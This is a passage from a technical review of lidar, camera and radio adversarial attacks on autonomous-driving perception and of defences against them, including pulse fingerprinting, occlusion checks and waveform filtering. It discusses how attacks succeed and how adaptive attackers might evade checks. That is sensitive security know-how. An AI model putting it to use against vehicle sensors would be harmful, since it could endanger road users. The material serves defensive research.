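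*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) provides measurements that a designer can use to set more realistic limits. Earlier physical tests had reached speeds of at most 5 km/h and distances of at most 15 metres. Sato and colleagues attacked lidars on a car driven at up to 60 km/h, from as far as 110 metres away. Higher speeds did not make the attacks noticeably less successful.

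In the removal tests, a pedestrian stood beside a straight, flat private road. The table shows how often the attack hid the pedestrian at 60 km/h, and how often the detector missed the pedestrian without an attack. Sensor B checks whether returning pulses are its own, so it required a different attack. The two sensors also used different detectors.

| Distance to pedestrian | Sensor A, attacked | Sensor A, no attack | Sensor B, attacked | Sensor B, no attack |
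|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

In the Sensor A results, the attack stays strong until the car is about 20 metres away, the braking distance at 60 km/h without reaction time. For Sensor B, the reported success rate at 20 to 30 metres was no higher than the rate at which the detector missed the pedestrian without an attack, so reporting it without this control would have been misleading.

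The attack's strength also varied between sensors. In indoor tests with stationary equipment, it removed all of Sensor B's points in a 20-degree sector and 90% in a 60-degree sector. ATLAS uses the same figures. For another sensor that also checks its pulses, the attack removed 96% of points in the 20-degree sector and 38% in the 60-degree sector. ATLAS's widest attack is therefore realistic for Sensor B but much too strong for the other sensor.

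To test injection, Sato and colleagues used an older sensor with predictable timing. With the car moving at 60 km/h, the phantom wall they inserted averaged 1,016 points at 20 to 30 metres, but only 248 at 50 to 60 metres. ATLAS's phantoms of 100 to 1,000 points are therefore a plausible size, although a real attacker may not be able to keep the number constant as the car approaches.

Sato and colleagues also attacked a car controlled by self-driving software. The car hit an inflatable car at up to 5 km/h after a removal attack, and stopped for a phantom wall when driving at up to 15 km/h. These tests show that false measurements can affect the car's behaviour, but they don't show how the software would respond at 60 km/h.

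### How many physical trials are enough?

Physical trials take time, so researchers often run only a few. Suppose an attack fails in all ten trials. The upper end of the exact 95% interval is the success rate $p$ at which ten failures in a row would still happen 2.5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.025, \qquad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/10} = 0.308$$

The attack could therefore have a true success rate of up to about 31%. By the same calculation, the robots that completed none of ten tasks under attack could have a true completion rate of up to about 31%.

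| Successes | Exact 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 0 of 40 | 0% to 9% |
| 27 of 40 | 51% to 81% |
| 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% |

After no successes, a researcher needs 72 trials to bring the upper end of the interval below 5%. Comparisons also need many trials. If an untrained robot succeeds in none of ten trials and a trained one in three, the gain could easily be due to chance. If the two robots were equally good and had three successes between them, all three would belong to the trained robot about 10.5% of the time. The spotlight experiment, with 40 trials per entry, is much more convincing. The robot succeeded 0 times with standard training and 27 times with ChromaGuard, and the two intervals are far apart.

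Counting recorded frames can make a small experiment look large. Sato and colleagues drove past the pedestrian four times at each speed and combined the frames from all four drives. Frames from one drive share the same aim, weather and road position, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If each drive counts as one trial, four successes in four drives are compatible with a true success rate as low as 40%. Similarly, replaying the same audio file ten times measures the reliability of that file more than that of the attack method.

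### What a convincing study would report

The following results would cover the main ways in which a claimed gain can mislead:

| Result to report | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Performance on normal inputs | Whether training has discarded useful information, such as colour |
| An adaptive attack on the trained model | Whether weak points remain that the training search missed |
| A physical mechanism left out of training | Whether training on laser light, for example, helps against ultrasound |
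| A device left out of training | Whether the gain depends on one lens, microphone or lidar |
| Hardware trials with exact intervals | Whether the simulated gain survives, and how certain it is |
| A model trained on ordinary noise | How much of the gain requires adversarial examples |

An adversarially trained model should be compared with one trained on noise, and both need the same amount of extra training. In radio, noise alone made Kim and colleagues' classifier more robust, so a comparison with a model trained with neither method can overstate the benefit of adversarial training. The "Hybrid" study makes a fairer comparison, in which its adversarially trained network did better than an earlier one trained with Gaussian noise and label smoothing.

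The hardware trials should test both models, with and without the attack, in random order. Otherwise a change in the light, the room or the aim of the laser during the day could look like an effect of the training. Simulated echoes like those in the radar studies can reduce the number of trials needed, if researchers check a sample of them against signals from a real transmitter.

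## When do filters, consistency checks or changes to the sensor work better?

Filters, consistency checks and sensor changes work better than adversarial training when they rely on something the attacker cannot easily copy, such as the way solid objects block light or a random pattern in the sensor's pulses. The best evidence comes from lidar. In one study, a check for impossible occlusion let through about 5% of phantom cars, while detectors trained on similar phantoms still reported 70 to 80% of them. The evidence is weaker for filters that clean up images or radio signals, because many tests used attacks that were not designed to get past the filter.

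### Sending an image back through the camera

*All You Need is RAW* (Zhang, Dong and Heide, 2021) proposed a filter that uses a neural network to estimate the camera's raw data from a finished photograph. A second network and a conventional image processor each turn that estimate back into a photograph, and the filter blends the two results with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. This process tends to remove fine adversarial patterns because the networks have learned what real raw data look like. When the researchers trained the networks on artificial raw data instead, accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks fell from 66% to 47%.

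They added the conventional processor partly because it has no usable gradient, which makes the filter harder to attack. This is deliberate gradient masking, so the important test is BPDA, which uses the real stage in the forward pass and a smooth approximation of it in the backward pass. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet photographs for this filter and three earlier ones.

| Filter | PGD, limit of 4/255 | BPDA |
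|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 21.7% | 0.1% |
| Smoothing by total variation | 44.4% | 6.4% |
| HGD, a learned denoiser | 50.1% | 0.0% |
| Raw-data reprocessing | 66.2% | 38.9% |

An attack designed for filters completely defeated the learned denoiser, which had seemed to halve the damage from PGD. Reprocessing resisted the attack much better, but Zhang and colleagues had to modify their method slightly for this test, and they did not compare it with adversarial training.

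The filter also works better against digital attacks than against sensor-level ones. A laser stripe is already present in the raw data, so a filter that restores realistic raw data is unlikely to remove it.

### Denoising a radio signal

*A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* compares a filter directly with adversarial training. The filter learns from clean radio signals only. During training, the algorithm mixes a signal $x$ with random noise $\varepsilon$,

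$$x_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\varepsilon$$

and a network learns to recover $x$. The loss is the squared error divided by $(1-t)^2$, so an error at $t = 0.85$ counts 44 times as much as the same error at $t = 0$.

In use, the network receives the signal and a fixed value of $t$, which controls how strongly it cleans. Lower values clean more strongly but also damage the signal. Accuracy on unattacked signals was only 37.7% at $t = 0.7$, compared with 80.4% at $t = 0.9$. The researchers chose $t = 0.85$ for the comparison.

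The experiments used 24 modulation types from RML2018.01a. The adversarially trained classifier learned from PGD perturbations with a limit of 0.16. The table shows accuracy under each attack at its strongest setting, which is a limit of 0.2 for the first three attacks. Some entries are upper bounds calculated from the smallest relative gain reported in the paper.

| Attack | Denoising | Adversarial training |
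|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 63.5% |
| PGD | 37.1% | At most 30.8% |
| PGD with momentum | 22.8% | At most 21.9% |
| AutoAttack | 37.8% | At most 26.5% |
| DeepFool | 60.1% | 30.2% |
| C&W | 61.3% | 32.1% |

The researchers conclude that adversarial training generalises poorly to unseen attack types. But AutoAttack and the momentum attack are mainly new ways to search for the same kind of perturbation, and against the momentum attack the denoiser's smallest relative gain was only 4%. The denoiser's big advantage is against DeepFool and C&W, which look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The resulting signal sits just on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary, so even light cleaning can push it back.

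That advantage might disappear if the attacker knows about the denoiser. The paper describes no attack computed through the denoiser. AutoAttack normally does more damage than PGD, but here it did slightly less, which could happen if both attacks targeted only the classifier. An adaptive attack would be easy to build, because the denoiser is an ordinary neural network that runs once per signal and provides gradients. The HGD result suggests that such an attack could change the ranking.

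The denoiser does take less compute to train, at 1.2 GPU-hours compared with 14.7 for adversarial training. A designer can also use both. Similarly, adding FeCo to adversarial training made speaker recognition more robust.

### Keeping only what the classifier needs

Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026), in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, try to discard the perturbation by compressing the signal. They start from the information-bottleneck objective, which favours an internal representation $Z$ with a high value of

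$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(Z;X)$$

Here $I(Z;Y)$ measures how much information $Z$ contains about the modulation type $Y$, and $I(Z;X)$ measures how much it contains about the received signal $X$. The weight $\beta$ sets the penalty on detail that doesn't help with the task. These quantities are too hard to compute exactly for a neural network, so training uses bounds on them.

The network converts each signal into 64 vectors and replaces each vector with one of 128 learned patterns, usually one that matches it closely. Each choice takes 7 bits to record, so the signal shrinks from 65,536 bits to 448.

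A small perturbation has no effect if every vector still maps to the same pattern, but it can grow if a vector switches to a different one. With patterns at 0 and 1, a change from 0.30 to 0.40 disappears because both values map to 0, while a change from 0.45 to 0.55 becomes a change from 0 to 1. An adaptive attacker would look for signals near the midpoint between two patterns.

Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic tested two versions on low-noise signals with six modulation types. One classifies the patterns directly, and the other rebuilds the signal from them and passes it to an ordinary classifier. Under PGD with a limit of 0.1, the ordinary classifier alone was about 33% accurate. Direct classification reached about 90%, and rebuilding reached over 95%. A similar filter without the fixed patterns reached 54%. They did not test adversarial training, so the study can't show whether it works better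 or worse than these defenses.

The attacks on direct classification used that model's own gradients, but the attacks on the rebuilding version appear to have targeted the ordinary classifier. Rebuilding may therefore have scored higher only because it faced an easier attack. Even the direct version may mask its gradients, because it replaces vectors in steps that are discrete and partly random. The published tests neither averaged over the random choices nor included a gradient-free attack.

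### Cars that light passes through

In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) note that a real car just ahead returns about 2,000 points, but just over 60 false points fooled three lidar detectors into detecting a nonexistent car more than 80% of the time. The detectors have learned that distant or partly hidden cars return few points, but they don't check whether a nearby car with few points has anything in front of it.

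The researchers' check, CARLO, looks for laser beams that pass through a detected car. For each box, it first calculates

$$g = \frac{\text{points behind the box}}{\text{all points in the same directions}}$$

If 2,000 beams are aimed at a phantom made of 60 points and the other 1,940 hit something behind it, $g$ is 1,940/2,000, or 97%. A solid car blocks most of the beams, so its $g$ is much lower. Points on the ground can make the two harder to tell apart, so CARLO passes unclear cases to a slower test. The slower test divides the box into small cells and calculates the share that beams have shown to be empty. It takes about 100 milliseconds per car, but using it only for unclear cases brings the average down to 8.5 milliseconds.

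CARLO reduced the average success rate of injection attacks to about 5.5%. It detected around 95% of phantoms, and at least 99.5% of the objects it flagged were phantoms. That last figure is its precision, which differs from its false-alarm rate, the share of real cars it flags. If CARLO flagged 950 of 1,000 phantoms and five real cars, its precision would be about 99.5%, but its false-alarm rate would be about 0.1% in a test with 4,000 real cars and 0.01% in a test with 40,000. When there is no attack, every alarm is false. Sun and colleagues report that the real cars CARLO flagged were all at least 40 metres away.

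They also trained two detectors on scenes with injected 60-point phantoms. The attack's success rate fell only from 83.6% to 70.1% for one detector and from 88.3% to 79.7% for the other, and detection of the hardest real cars dropped by more than 10%. The detectors had to learn to reject sparse phantoms while still accepting sparse real cars, and they made poor use of the occlusion that distinguishes the two. However, the phantoms came from a fixed library, and the training did not search for the ones most likely to fool the detectors.

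Changing the model's input worked much better. Sun and colleagues added a network that processes the scene from the lidar's position, where hidden objects appear next to whatever hides them, so the model can learn to use occlusion. The network gives each point a probability of belonging to a car, and the detector uses these probabilities. The average success rate of attacks fell from 80% to about 2.3%, while average precision on moderately difficult cars fell by 2 to 3 points.

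Sun and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on both defences, and neither succeeded. But the attacker could only move or rotate a whole group of points, not rearrange them. The phantoms also had at most 200 points, fewer than the phantom wall in the later driving tests. A denser phantom leaves fewer gaps, so the 2020 detection rates may not apply to current equipment. CARLO also cannot help against removal attacks, because they leave no bounding box to check.

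### Making the lidar unpredictable

A lidar can also make attacks harder by randomly varying when it fires its pulses. The attacker can then no longer time the false pulses correctly, so the phantom's points scatter. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), a study of attacks on lidar navigation, recommends this defence against injection because its own attack works only if the attacker knows the scan pattern.

Random timing protects much less against attacks that use a rapid stream of pulses to remove objects from the lidar's view, because some of the pulses will arrive while the lidar is listening for echoes, whenever it fires. Some sensors therefore send two pulses with a random interval between them and accept only echoes with the same interval. Sato and colleagues designed a removal attack that still works against such sensors. If the attacker's pulses are 100 nanoseconds apart and the sensor tolerates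 an error of 20 nanoseconds either way, about 40% of random intervals will match the gap between two of the attacker's pulses by chance.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, present a lidar chip designed to vary the relative strength of the two pulses as well. Distance and surface weaken both pulses by the same factor, so the ratio survives the trip. The receiver accepts an echo only if

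$$|\Delta\hat t - \Delta t| \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad |\hat r - r| \le \epsilon$$

where $\Delta t$ and $r$ are the interval and ratio sent, the hats mark measured values, and $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ are the tolerances. A stream of equally strong pulses has a ratio of 1 and fails when the sensor expects 5:3.

In a test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, all measurements failed under attack without this defence, and 73% succeeded with it. When there was no attack, all measurements succeeded with or without the defence. However, the researchers emulated the defence by scanning the scene twice at different laser strengths and applying the check to the recordings afterwards. The chip has not yet done this in real time with random pairs.

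The attack also already existed and was not designed to defeat the new check. An adaptive attacker could vary the strength of each pulse. If each pair had a 10% chance of matching and ten independent pairs arrived in time, there would be a 65% chance of at least one match. An attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses could copy both the interval and the ratio, and Nonaka and colleagues say this would need another defence.

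Training could help with the measurements that remain missing. A detector could learn from scans with about a quarter of the points removed, which is much easier than learning from scans with no points in the attacked area.

### Training a filter on the full waveform

A lidar usually records the returning light over time, picks the strongest peak and discards the rest. When an attacker jams the receiver with rapid pulses, the strongest peak is usually one of those pulses, but the real echo may still be in the waveform as a weaker peak.

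Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, trained a network to tell real echoes from the attacker's pulses. Many lidars fire several lasers at once. The attacker's wide beam reaches all the receivers with the same pattern of pulses, while real echoes differ because each laser hits a different spot. The network labels each moment in the waveform as background, echo or attack, and the sensor then picks the strongest remaining peak.

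The training data were entirely simulated, and the attacker's pulses had random strengths and small random delays. The table shows detection quality on simulated attacks, scored on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Points recovered | Detection quality |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3.4% | 0.0 |
| Subtract the average of five waveforms | 38.3% | 1.5 |
| Network, one waveform at a time | 68.0% | 0.9 |
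| Network, five simultaneous waveforms | 86.1% | 63.3 |
| No attack | – | 69.9 |

Comparing receivers made most of the difference. Without it, the network recovered two-thirds of the points, but the detector still found almost nothing.

The defence also worked on a real lidar under a real jamming attack without further training, perhaps because the simulated attacks were harsher than the real one. In stationary tests, it recovered 92% of the vehicles that the attack had erased, and in driving tests at up to 30.5 km/h, it recovered 73%. This is stronger physical evidence than there is for most of the simulated training discussed so far. Yoshida and colleagues did not analyse false objects separately in the driving tests. They suggest running the network only after another system has detected jamming, and cite detection rates of at least 90% at cruising speed.

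Their method combines a filter with training on random attacks, but it doesn't search for worst-case attacks. Adding such a search looks feasible because the simulated pulses have smooth shapes, so gradients could be used to adjust their timing and strength. The search would also test an obvious adaptive attack, in which every receiver gets the same pattern but the network mistakes some of the pulses for echoes. Sending each receiver a different pattern would be harder, since Yoshida and colleagues estimate that it would take several beams no wider than a millimetre, aimed at a moving sensor.

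### When the measurement is gone

The network succeeds because the jamming hides the echo without destroying it. A saturated sensor loses the information completely. In the camera model that Zhang and colleagues use, a pixel's reading is, apart from noise,

$$b + \kappa\,\min(e_s,\; e)$$

where $e$ is the number of electrons that the light releases, $e_s$ is the most the pixel can hold, and $b$ and $\kappa$ are constants. Suppose a pixel can hold 10,000 electrons and a laser adds 50,000. A dark coat that contributes 500 and a bright wall that contributes 2,000 then give the same reading. If the whole image looks like this, adversarial training can only teach the model to guess whichever answer is more common. Nonaka and colleagues' check has the same limit, since the ratio of the pulses means nothing once the receiver saturates.

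The missing information then has to come from memory or another sensor, and both have weaknesses. The memory module in ATLAS helped against removal but mostly made injection easier, and adversarial training on one of two combined sensors sometimes weakened the other.

*D-SLAMSpoof* compares the position calculated from lidar with inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's acceleration and rotation and do not respond to laser light. This suppressed sudden position errors during an attack, but the researchers found it hard to choose the check's settings for an unknown route. Inertial sensors can also replace lidar only briefly, because their errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² puts the estimated position off by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 18 metres after a minute. An attacker who shifts the lidar-based position slowly enough could stay within the margin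 that the check must allow for this drift.
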